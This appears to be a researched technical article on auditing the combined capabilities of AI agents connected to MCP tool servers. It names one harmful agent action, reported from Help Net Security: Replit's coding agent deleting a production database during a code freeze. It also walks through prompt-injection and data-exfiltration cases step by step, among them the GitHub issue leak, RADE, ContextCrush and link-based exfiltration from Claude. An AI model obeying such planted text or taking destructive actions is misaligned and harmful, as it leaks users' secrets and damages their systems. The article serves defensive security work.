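# Auditing the combined capabilities of an AI agent's session

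## How an agent's session is put together from tool servers

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that gives it tools, such as ones for searching a database, opening a file or sending an email, and carries out the tool calls the model makes. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server or tool server. Anyone can write one, and any agent that supports the protocol can connect to it.

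*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A user can connect several tool servers to one agent, and the combination can let an attacker steal data or run code even when a security reviewer finds nothing wrong with any single server. The reviewer should therefore examine the session, meaning one run of an agent with its tools, skills and credentials and the context they share. The context is the text the model receives before it produces its next output, including the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned.

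### Host, client and server

In MCP, the application that runs the model is called the host. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that talks only to that server. The server can be a process on the user's own computer or a service on the internet.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the specification's design page, assigns most of the responsibility to the host, which controls connections, enforces security policy, handles the user's consent and gathers context from all its clients. Servers should be very easy to build and easy to combine, so the protocol requires little of them. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers.

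The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026 and replaced the version of 25 November 2025. The protocol's lead maintainers have set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). The July change matters to anyone reading older work on MCP security, because until then a client and a server opened their connection with a handshake, and remote connections could carry a session identifier. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the removal of both. Every request now stands alone and carries its own protocol version.

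The old protocol session joined one client to one server, whereas an agent's session can span a dozen servers and exists only in the host.

### A session, step by step

For example, an agent might have three servers, each from a different publisher. Server W fetches web pages, server F reads files on the user's computer, and server M sends messages to any address. To keep the example simple, W's code accepts only web addresses on a fixed list, one of which is a public forum where anybody can post. Without the list, W could also send data out, because a web request delivers any text in its address.

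The user asks the agent to find out on the forum why a program keeps crashing, check the matching setting in a project folder, and message a colleague with the fix. This ordinary request needs all three servers.

The host starts by creating three clients. A client can check which protocol features its server supports before requesting the server's tools, but Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in announcing the July version that this check is optional.

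Each server returns a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments. It may also have annotations about how the tool behaves, though Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The list can change over time. It can also depend on the user's credentials, so that a server offers only the tools the user is allowed to use.

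Each server writes its own list of tools. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that a typical host shows the model the whole list, so connecting to a server means accepting every tool it advertises now or later. Metere's company ships a product that restricts this, so it has an interest in this criticism, but the specification does let a server change its list after the user has connected.

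Next the host puts the descriptions into the model's context, where they can take up a lot of space. Willison noted in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* that GitHub's official server alone used tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments). Some hosts now load a tool's definition only when the model needs it. Anthropic claims that this can cut the context used in set-ups with several servers by more than 85%, a figure repeated in Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*. Loading definitions this way complicates counting tools, because the model may have only a few definitions in its context at a given moment while the session still gives it access to all the other tools.

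The model now selects a tool by producing a structured call with the tool's name and arguments, in this case W's fetch tool and the address of a forum thread. The host passes the call to the client for W, and the client sends it to W, so the model does not contact W directly.

Before sending a tool call to the server, the host can refuse it or ask the user. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The protocol doesn't prescribe how to involve the user, so one host may ask about every call and another about none.

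W returns the text of the thread, and the host adds it to the context. Results can also be images, audio, structured data or links to further material. The model reads the thread, finds that the crash comes from a wrong timeout value, and produces a second call for F to read the project's configuration file. The host adds the file's contents to the same context. The model's third call gives M the colleague's address and a message that quotes the faulty line.

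Servers W, F and M never communicated directly. M still received a line from a private file, because the model read the line in F's result and wrote it into an argument of its call to M. The line arrived as ordinary text in an ordinary call, so the transfer happened even though the isolation between the servers never failed.

MCP's designers intend it to work this way. In the specification's example, one tool creates a shopping cart and returns an identifier, which the model has to supply when it calls the tool that adds an item. The July announcement recommends this arrangement over hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. A planned extension will be a partial exception. According to @IT's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026), it will let Claude send PDFs, spreadsheets and images to a server without their contents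 passing through the context window. The servers will still need no link to each other.

### Capabilities and their union

A capability, in the sense that matters for an audit, is a kind of effect that a tool makes possible. Reading private files is one, and sending data out is another. (The MCP specification uses the same word for something else, namely the protocol features that a client or server supports. A server that declares the "tools" capability has disclosed only that it offers tools, and nothing about what they can do.)

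Write C(W) for the set of capabilities that server W supplies, and likewise for the others. The capability union of the example session is

U = C(W) ∪ C(F) ∪ C(M)

and it has three members: reading text that outsiders can write, reading private files, and sending data out. No single server supplies more than one of them. A complete count would also take in any tools built into the host and anything that the session's skills add.

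A skill is a package that an agent loads to gain an ability. Anthropic describes its own skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that Claude loads when relevant to the task. The usual distinction is that a server gives the agent access to something, while a skill explains how to use that access. One skill can direct several servers. Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* (2025) gives the example of a competitive-analysis skill that searches a company's internal documents on Google Drive, pulls competitors' code from GitHub and gathers market data from the web.

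A skill's instructions alone add nothing to the capability union, but they make some sequences of calls much more likely. The sequence in Anthropic's example spans private and public sources. If a skill also includes scripts and the host executes them, the skill can add a capability that none of the servers has.

Skills and servers have recently become harder to distinguish because a server can now supply skills along with its tools. Anthropic opened a public beta of this feature on 24 November 2026, announced in *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). A client asks for a server's skills much as it asks for its tools. *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one safeguard, a manifest that comes with each skill and gives the size and a checksum of every file. An approval applies only to that exact manifest. A checksum can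 show that a file has not changed since someone approved it, but not that its instructions were sound, and Diario TI found nothing in the announcement about how anyone reviews them. For an audit, this means that one connection may now deliver both the access and the instructions for using it.

### Untrusted content and prompt injection

Untrusted content is text that an outsider can write and the agent may read. The forum thread is an obvious example. An email inbox is less obvious, because it belongs to the user even though strangers can send messages to it. Surapani and colleagues use the inbox to show that a tool endpoint is both something the agent needs authority to open and a source of text that nobody on the user's side has vetted.

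In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in untrusted content as if its user had given them. This is possible because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the forum thread all reach the model as text in one context, and the model has to work out from that text which parts are instructions and which are information. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the models sometimes make mistakes.

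Surapani and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation as well as a weakness of models. In their account, the content at a tool endpoint takes on the authority of the human at the top of the chain. The person who wrote the forum post has no right to open the user's files, but the agent does, so if the agent acts on the post, the writer in effect gains that right.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

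The principle of least privilege, which security engineers used long before there were language models, holds that a component should have only the authority its current task requires. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) apply it to the tools a model can see, which they regard as temporary authority. In their example, an agent asked to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If those tools are available while it reads a message from an attacker, the only protection left is that the model may refuse to misuse them. The principle is harder to apply when a task needs several powers, as the crash report does. Iyer and Babu also grade the risk of each tool separately, and they concede that a tool which is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others.

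A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. Suppose a print service is allowed to read every file on an office network, and an employee who is not allowed to see the payroll asks it to print the payroll. The service can print the file without breaking any rule about its own access, and the employee then sees the salaries. Iyer and Babu call language-model agents confused deputies by construction, because they act on natural-language instructions that may come from an adversary. Metere criticizes MCP on similar grounds and adds that there is no check between the model's decision and the outgoing request. That last claim is true only of hosts that ignore the specification's advice to ask the user first.

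### What a tool may do, can do and does

What a tool has permission to do, what it is able to do, and what the agent does with it are different things, though discussions of agent security often conflate them. In the example session, they differ as follows.

| Server | Permission | Ability | Use in this session |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Fetch pages on the fixed list | Fetch pages on the fixed list, including ones where anybody can post | Fetches one forum thread |
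| F | Read the project folder | Read every file that the user's account can open | Reads one configuration file |
| M | Message colleagues | Message any address | Sends one message to one colleague |

For W, permission and ability match, because the server's own code enforces the list. F and M allow more than the user has permitted. The user has told the agent to keep to the project folder and to write only to colleagues, but no program enforces those limits, which exist only as text in the context. A prompt injection that changes what the model does can make it break those limits. Gaps like F's appear to be common. Surapani and colleagues cite research that found MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host machines.

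A permission limits what an agent can do only if some program enforces it. The user's credentials can impose a limit if they give the server access to only one folder. The host can also impose one. Metere describes a host that connects to Google's Gmail server with a short list of permitted tools, for reading and composing mail, and refuses a call to any other tool before the request reaches the network. This limit holds regardless of which tools the server advertises or the model tries to call.

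A log records the last column. The specification recommends that clients keep such a log, and it is indispensable after an incident, but it is a poor guide to what could have happened. The log of the crash report would contain three unremarkable calls and would look the same whether F could read one folder or the whole disk. An audit of the capability union covers the ability column, meaning what the session's tools could do together if the model made the wrong calls.

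## How individually safe servers combine into an exploitable agent

In the crash-report example, servers W, F and M all do what their publishers promise. Suppose now that a stranger has replied in the forum thread. The reply contains a plausible fix and also some instructions for any AI agent that reads it. The stranger has no account on the user's computer and never connects to it. The attack goes as follows:

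1. Untrusted content enters the session. The user asks about the crash, the model calls W, and W returns the thread with the stranger's reply in it.
2. The model uses another server's authority. If it takes the stranger's instructions for part of its task, it calls F to read a file outside the project folder, such as one that stores passwords. F opens the file because the user's account can open it.
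3. A third capability carries the result out. The model calls M with an address that the stranger controls and copies the passwords into the message.

All three calls are well formed, and each server does an ordinary task. The failure comes from combining them, which lets a forum post determine what F reads and where M writes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, point out that nobody is responsible for the rule that would stop text from the network from authorising a file read and then a send. One publisher is responsible for network access and another for file access, the host selects the tools, and the user interface may handle consent.

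The attack doesn't always need three servers or this order of steps. If the model has already read a private file at the user's request before it reads the stranger's reply, the attacker only needs it to make the sending call. If W weren't restricted to a fixed list of addresses, it could also send the data out, so W and F would be enough.

### The lethal trifecta

The theft fails if the session lacks any one of these capabilities. Without W, the stranger's words never reach the model. Without F, the model has no private files to give away, and without M it has nowhere to send them.

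The software developer Simon Willison gave the combination its usual name. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, defines it as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal the data. Call this set T. In the notation used earlier for capabilities,

T ⊆ U, although T ⊄ C(W), T ⊄ C(F) and T ⊄ C(M)

so a reviewer who looks for T in each server separately finds nothing, while one who looks for it in the capability union U finds it at once.

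Willison published the post on 16 June 2025, about three weeks after he first used the phrase in a comment on an attack through GitHub's tool server. He had also coined the term "prompt injection" some years before, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

Willison's June post lists more than a dozen products in which he had seen this kind of theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. A company can do that when it controls the whole product, but no vendor controls the combination when a user connects tools from several publishers. Willison thinks MCP makes this more likely because it encourages people to mix tools.

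An attacker needs all three capabilities in the trifecta to steal data, but success also depends on the model following the injected instructions, which it may do in one run and not in the next. His claim that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent with all three therefore goes beyond what the definition supports.

A way to send data out is often the hardest of the three to recognise. Any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link to click can provide one. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records two examples from 2026. In May, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could send data out even though they went to the user, because they could contain images from outside websites. Opening one made the user's computer send a request to an address the attacker chose.

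The other example, from July, concerned the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic allowed it to visit only addresses that the user typed, that a search returned, or that appeared as links on a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's operator by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

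### Honest servers steered by outside text

An honest server here means one whose publisher intends no harm, though it may still contain mistakes. An accurate check of a single server would find any faulty code or malicious instructions in it. Such a check would have been enough in some of the documented cases but not in others, which is easy to miss because people tend to cite the cases together.

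Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes the attack that most closely matches the three steps above. Researchers at Snyk, a security vendor, connected two servers to an agent in LibreChat, an open-source chat application. Anthropic's official fetch server supplied both the untrusted content and a way to send data out, since it could request any address. The community server markdownify-mcp, which converts web pages and files to Markdown (a plain-text format), supplied access to local files. The user asked for one web page. The agent fetched it, followed instructions hidden in it, used the converter to open a system file that lists user accounts, and requested an address on the attacker's server with the file's contents attached. It never asked for confirmation.

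The converter had its own bug, which was that it opened any file path it received without checking it. Snyk reported the bug to the maintainer on 6 May 2025 and supplied a fix the next day, which the maintainer merged. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) lists versions before 1.0.0 as vulnerable.

Zheng and colleagues use this case to argue that hardening each server does not explain what happens when two correctly functioning servers run together. The argument is sound, but the example does not quite fit it, because one of the two servers had a bug that an accurate check would have found. The repair still leaves the route in place, so any private file that the corrected converter is still allowed to open could be sent out the same way. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current model would follow the instructions on such a page.

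The attack that prompted Willison's phrase required no bug. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user running Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, connected to GitHub's official server. The user has several private repositories and a public one, where anybody can file an issue (a bug report). When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, one of them led it to read the private repositories and write what it found in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

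Invariant's researchers concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the server's code was not at fault. They recommended narrowing the agent's access and limiting it to one repository per session, a rule their company's product can enforce. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose to allow every call.

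The attack involved only one server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that he had worried about people combining several servers, and that GitHub's server had all three parts of the trifecta by itself. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a session with one server is safe. A scan of that server could have caught the danger, but only if it checked the server's capabilities against the trifecta as well as looking for faulty code.

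Invariant Labs (2025) calls such a path a toxic flow, meaning a sequence of tool calls through which untrusted content can cause a leak or a harmful action. By July 2025 the company was Snyk's research division, so two of the most cited demonstrations come from one commercial group that sells scanners. Both demonstrations include enough published detail for others to check the mechanism.

In ContextCrush, a more recent case, the server supplied only the attacker's text. Upstash's Context7 server gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. It had about 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. The security vendor Noma found that Context7 passed on custom instructions for AI agents without filtering them, so an attacker's instructions could reach a developer's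 agent along with the documentation it had requested. In the version that Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes, the agent then used its other tools to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled.

Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* scores it 6.4 out of 10, or medium. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) dates the official vulnerability record to 18 August 2026. VulnCheck lists every version up to 2.1.2 as affected and describes no fix. An accurate check of Context7 would have found the unfiltered instructions, but they could have done little damage in a session with no other tools. Filtering them would not make the documentation trustworthy, because outsiders write that too.

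*MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) describes the case with the most servers, an attack called retrieval-agent deception (RADE). An attacker plants instructions in a public file about some topic and waits for the file to reach the victim's computer. In the demonstration, the topic was MCP. The user had indexed a collection of files with a server for Chroma, a database that retrieves passages by topic, and asked Claude to look up "MCP" and run the results. The Chroma server returned the attacker's text. A server named "everything" then read the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include secret keys, and found the user's OpenAI and Hugging Face keys. The Slack server posted both keys to the whole company.

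This attack required no bug in any of the three servers, but it did require the user to tell the agent to run whatever it retrieved. The keys went to the victim's colleagues, so an outsider would still have needed access to the company's Slack. Radosevich and Halloran report no fixes from the servers' publishers. They recommend stricter file permissions and offer a scanner they built.

### A malicious server among honest ones

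A different kind of attack comes from the server's publisher. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) added fewer than 25 lines to the beginners' example weather server in Anthropic's documentation. The new lines gave the server a prompt template (ready-made instructions that the user can select) and a tool that posts data to an outside address. The template presented the user's bank balance as useful for weather advice, such as whether to take a taxi or a bus.

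The session also had a non-malicious server connected to one author's own account at the bank Monzo. When he asked for a forecast in Claude Desktop, the agent followed the weather server's instructions. It read his balance through the banking server and sent it out through the weather server, along with his location and the time.

Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent out the balance. The researcher, acting as the victim, accepted each time, so the experiment shows that the tools were sufficient for the attack but not how many real users would approve the calls. Croce and South concede that a careful user might wonder why a weather service needs to send data elsewhere. They report no fix but propose that the protocol let users mark a server as sensitive and restrict how other servers may interact with it.

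Later tests also found gaps in the approval step. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a 2026 trial by the vendor Ox Security. A malicious server requested a harmless file, the user granted it permanent permission, and the server then obtained a file of secrets without a further prompt. Anthropic replied that the permission was working as documented. The trial used Haiku 3.5, a 2024 model, but the missing prompt was due to the host's settings.

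The same thing can happen outside MCP. In July 2026 the vendor Manifold Security showed that any browser extension could forge a mouse click to start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, which has access to the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Claude's extension never checked whether the click was real. In the mode that lets Claude act without asking, Claude read this data without notifying the user.

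Malicious instructions are often in text, so a check that covers only code will miss them. Ox Security found prompt injection and tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 16% had code that runs during installation or import. A check that also reads the descriptions can in principle find a malicious server so that the user can remove it, but this does not help if the danger comes from combining servers that are not malicious.

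| Case | Where the instructions came from | What supplied the private data | How the data left | What an accurate check of each server would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Web page, through the fetch server | File converter | Fetch server | Unchecked file paths in the converter |
| Invariant Labs | Public issue, through GitHub's server | GitHub's server | GitHub's server | No faulty code, but the whole trifecta in one server |
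| ContextCrush | Custom instructions, through Context7 | The agent's file access | GitHub issue | Unfiltered instructions in Context7 |
| RADE | Public file, through Chroma's server | The "everything" server | Slack server | No faulty code and no malice |
| Croce and South | The weather server itself | Banking server | Weather server | A malicious weather server |

Of the five, only RADE involves several servers that would all pass, but it also requires the most from the user. The GitHub case has a more realistic request but only one server. Together they make it hard to doubt that faultless servers can combine into an agent that leaks, because RADE shows a leak across several servers and the GitHub case shows that an ordinary user's request can lead to one. A demonstration with several faultless servers and an everyday request would still be better evidence than either.

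*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) describes research from late 2026 by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin on chains of agents inside organisations. One agent receives an outsider's instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task. The next agent carries it out because it trusts another agent inside the network, though it might have refused the same request from outside. Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting, while Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection.

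The demonstrations covered systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US federal government, among others. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* compares the situation to a building where each protocol guards its own front door and nobody watches the corridor between them. But at least some of these attacks used bugs in individual components. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, for example, followed redirects to internal network addresses without properly checking them. The flaw was rated 8 out of 10 for severity, and Google fixed it by restricting the addresses the tool could reach.

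Zheng and colleagues took a more systematic approach. They translated the rules of five agent protocols, including MCP, into formal models and had a program search for sequences of steps that break a safety property. The program found 30 failures that appeared only when the researchers combined protocols. These failures occurred in formal models and may be easier or harder to cause in a real deployment, but they do not depend on a gullible user or an old language model.

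### Outcomes other than theft

A session without the lethal trifecta can still be dangerous. An attacker needs private data and a way to send it out only for data theft; untrusted content and one powerful tool are enough for other kinds of harm.

Running an attacker's code is the clearest example. Besides the file converter, Snyk examined aws-mcp-server, which runs commands for Amazon's cloud service. The server was meant to accept only Amazon's own commands, but an attacker could easily bypass its check by adding another command after a valid one. A developer using the code editor Cursor opened a file from an attacker's repository and later asked for a list of storage folders. The agent added the attacker's command to the end of an ordinary one. Cursor asked the developer to approve the call, but it looked like the request the developer had just made. The maintainer had fixed the bug completely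 by 10 April 2025, two days after Snyk reported it.

The session needed no separate tool for reading private files or sending messages, because code of the attacker's choosing can do both for itself.

Sometimes the agent also downloads what it runs. Help Net Security describes an attack called DockerDash, in which an attacker hid instructions in the metadata of a Docker image, a packaged program that others can download. Docker's AI assistant fetched the image, inspected it, and ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. Willison worries about a less conspicuous version, in which a project's instructions for running its tests include installing a malicious helper package. Developers often want agents to install helper packages, so the request is unlikely to raise suspicion.

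Permission to write files can be enough for an attack. In a second RADE demonstration, Radosevich and Halloran used only the Chroma and filesystem servers. The agent read the planted text and added the attacker's key to the file that controls who can log in to the computer remotely. The attacker could then log in after the session, even though no data had left during it.

An agent needs even fewer capabilities to make destructive changes than to steal data. According to VulnCheck's advisory on ContextCrush, the planted instructions could delete a developer's files as well as steal credentials. An attacker also used a malicious pull request to insert instructions to wipe the local disk and cloud resources into Amazon's Q coding extension. Blocking the agent from sending data out, which Willison regards as the easiest remedy for theft, would not prevent deletion.

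Some of this harm occurs without an attacker. Help Net Security reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. An agent with access to both private files and a public channel may also leak data by copying it from one to the other in the course of its work. The MCPHunt benchmark measures such leaks.

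## Why the host may not see the combined capabilities

The host has every server's tool list, relays every call and receives every result, so no other component is better placed to detect a dangerous combination of tools. It can still miss one because tool lists describe operations but not what they make possible together, and because hosts usually decide whether to allow calls one at a time.

### What a tool list leaves out

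Server F in the crash-report example reads files. Under Model Context Protocol's current specification, F's entry in the tool list has a name, a description and an argument schema, and may also include a display title, icons, a schema for results, and annotations. The argument schema shows that F takes a file path, and a schema for results would show that it returns text, but neither shows which paths F can open or whether the text is private.

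Roots, a feature of Model Context Protocol, lets a client tell a server which folders to work in. It was deprecated in July 2026, and developers are advised to pass folders in tool arguments or in the server's configuration instead. The model writes the tool arguments, so a folder passed as an argument won't restrain a model following an attacker's instructions. Roots never guaranteed a limit either, because the protocol leaves enforcement to the server or the host, as *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

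Annotations come closest to describing capabilities. A March blog post about them lists four yes-or-no hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The last three columns below give truthful answers for the example session.

| Hint | Question | Assumed if missing | W (fetches pages) | F (reads files) | M (sends messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
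| destructiveHint | Can it delete or overwrite things? | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with anything outside? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A host can't tell from these answers whether the session has the lethal trifecta. F's answers would be the same if it read only a public dictionary stored on the disk. W's answers would be the same if it had no fixed list of addresses and so could send data out.

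The read-only hint can make an attack easier. In the maintainers' example, a host skips the confirmation dialog when a trusted server marks a tool as read-only. Both tools in Snyk's attack could arguably have carried that hint, since one fetched pages and the other converted files. If they had, a host following this example would have allowed the whole theft without a prompt.

No field records how sensitive a tool's data is, whether an outsider could have written its output, or where the tool can send data. The open-world hint gives some idea of whether the output is untrusted, but "external" can mean anything beyond the user's computer or anything beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs.

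The maintainers accept that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". They quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed labelling each tool by whether it reads private data, sees untrusted content or can send data out. GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted a similar proposal, SEP-1913. According to the discussion page for a related Model Context Protocol proposal, *SEP-1862*, the draft would let a server mark individual results as sensitive, private or from an open-world source, and would set rules for keeping those marks as the data moves. A prototype by kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, would also have servers declare where inputs and outputs go. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists SEP-1913 as a draft, and the July specification adopted none of these fields.

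New fields would help only with honest servers. During the original review of annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The specification responded by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers report that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it, so they usually trust a malicious server's hints too. A host could do better by accepting only the hints that make a tool look more dangerous, since a server has little to gain from falsely claiming that it contacts the outside world.

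### Approval one call at a time

Under the general principles in the November 2025 version of the specification, hosts had to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The current page on tools recommends confirmation for "sensitive operations" but doesn't define them.

Claude Desktop asks for approval of every call by default, while Claude for Chrome has a mode in which it never asks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses the servers' annotations to help decide which calls need approval, according to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a third-party guide. The guide argues that without annotations, a host must either prompt the developer too often or assume that everything is safe.

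Even a host that asks for approval of every call presents the calls separately. Suppose that in the crash-report session the project's configuration file contains a database password, and the stranger's reply in the forum recommends sending the complete file to a support address for diagnosis. The user sees requests to fetch the thread, read the configuration file, and send a message about the crash, all of which fit the task. The last prompt shows the support address but not that the model got it from a stranger, so the user would have to connect the address with the thread to see the problem.

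Annotations don't supply that connection, because they are fixed before the session starts. M's hints are the same before and after the model has read the stranger's reply. As of March 2026, the maintainers knew of no MCP client that displayed annotations in its approval prompts. They also say that developers of autonomous agents find confirmations disruptive and rely on sandboxing (running a program with restricted access to the computer), while companies want more annotations than exist.

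### What the protocol rules allow

Zheng and colleagues looked for the same weakness in the protocols themselves. They identify four controls that fail together in Snyk's attack:

- Text from a web page influences later tool calls.
- The host can use one server's network access and another's file access in the same task.
- The user's consent to summarise a page isn't separated from consent to read a local file and send it out.
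- The log shows a series of valid calls, with nothing to mark the harmful sequence.

Stopping any of the first three failures could have prevented the theft. A better log would only have helped somebody notice it.

The researchers built their formal models with AgentThread, which extracts rules from a protocol's documents and writes them in TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and steps. AgentThread also records who each rule applies to and whether it is mandatory or only recommended. A search program called a model checker then tries sequences of up to 12 operations and returns the shortest one that breaks a given rule. Where they could, the researchers replayed these sequences on real software.

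The combined model joins the models of two protocols and adds steps for the host, or another program that carries information between them. Each added step requires a specific right, such as writing to the model's context or using the network. A sequence that reads a file and sends it out therefore needs both file and network rights, and the result shows which rights made the sequence possible.

The 30 failures mentioned earlier came from tests of 43 security requirements on eight pairings of protocols. For two MCP servers used together, the model checker found violations of five of seven requirements, including an injection that passed from one server to the other. For MCP combined with A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, it found violations of seven of nine. In one of these, text from an MCP tool led an agent to gain more authority than anyone had granted it, and neither protocol's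 log recorded the whole path.

The researchers also ran 80 tests on real software. MCP's official programming library passed five kinds of planted instruction through unchanged, and the official fetch, SQLite and Git servers did the same with all 11 kinds tried on them. The researchers recorded 32 gaps in responsibility. In 18 of them, a specification assigned a duty but the library had no mechanism to carry it out. No protocol made anybody responsible for what happens between two servers.

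The figure of 30 out of 43 doesn't estimate how many deployments are insecure, because the researchers chose the requirements, and many come from their own framework rather than from a protocol's mandatory rules. They also didn't model how a language model behaves, combined protocols only in pairs, and tested only two of the eight pairings on real software. A requirement that held for 12 operations could still fail in a longer session.

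One of their stronger criticisms is that MCP requires servers to sanitise tool outputs (remove dangerous content), but the official library doesn't do this. However, it is hard to see how a server that fetches web pages could comply. In the crash-report example, the user is looking for an instruction like "Change the timeout to 30 seconds" in a forum post. The server can't distinguish useful instructions from harmful ones because it doesn't have the user's request. The host does, but the specification only recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model.

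AgentThread analysed the November 2025 specification. The July version removed protocol sessions, so some findings are obsolete, such as the finding that credentials remained valid after a session closed. It still requires servers to sanitise and only recommends confirmation and logging for clients, so the findings that depend on those rules should still apply.

### Code that does more than its description

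The example session assumed that each server's description was accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked this assumption for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They treat a tool T as a pair of a description and its code, and define an inconsistency as

DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

where Φ is what the tool is for and Ψ is its effects on its surroundings. A tool is inconsistent if its purpose differs from its description or if it has any effect that the description omits. Their example is a weather tool that also saves which cities the user asks about and reports each query to an analytics service. The developer may mean no harm, but an auditor who relied on the description would miss that the tool sends data out.

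The researchers used a language model to compare the code with the description. To reduce the effect of leading questions, they asked it in one prompt whether the two agreed and in another whether they conflicted, and used a third prompt when the two answers differed. The model found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools, about 1,900, most of them from a small share of the servers.

The 9.93% figure overstates the problem for a session audit, because only some of those tools have the dangerous fault, which is undisclosed functions or effects. The most common fault was overclaiming, where a description promises something the code can't do. An audit based on such a description would count a capability that doesn't exist, which wastes effort but doesn't hide a real capability.

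Even an accurate description can hide a capability if the code fails to enforce its limits. Huang and colleagues studied this for local servers that, like F, can open any file the user's account can open. In their definition, a tool t is at fault when

Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)

Reach(t) is everything an attacker can make tool t read or write by influencing its arguments. B(t; d) is the access that the tool's description and deployment d justify.

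The researchers planted fake credentials outside the justified area and confirmed 150 cases. In most of them, an unrestricted server returned the credentials, while a sandbox blocked the same request and still let the tool do its ordinary work. They also found that 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) appeared to have file access although their main purpose was something else. They treat that number only as a reason to look closer, because some servers, such as those that store an agent's memories, have good reason to save files. A language model helped draw the boundaries, and the researchers didn't measure how accurate those boundaries were.

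### Capability passed through files

Two tools can also have a combined effect that neither call reveals. Git, which tracks changes to a project's files, "stages" a file before recording it. Anthropic's Git server had one tool for staging files and another for showing what was staged. The staging tool didn't check whether a file belonged to the project, so an attacker could get the agent to stage a private key from elsewhere on the disk and then ask to see the staged changes. The first call read the key but didn't return it, and the second returned the key without opening anything outside the project. Anthropic has fixed the bug.

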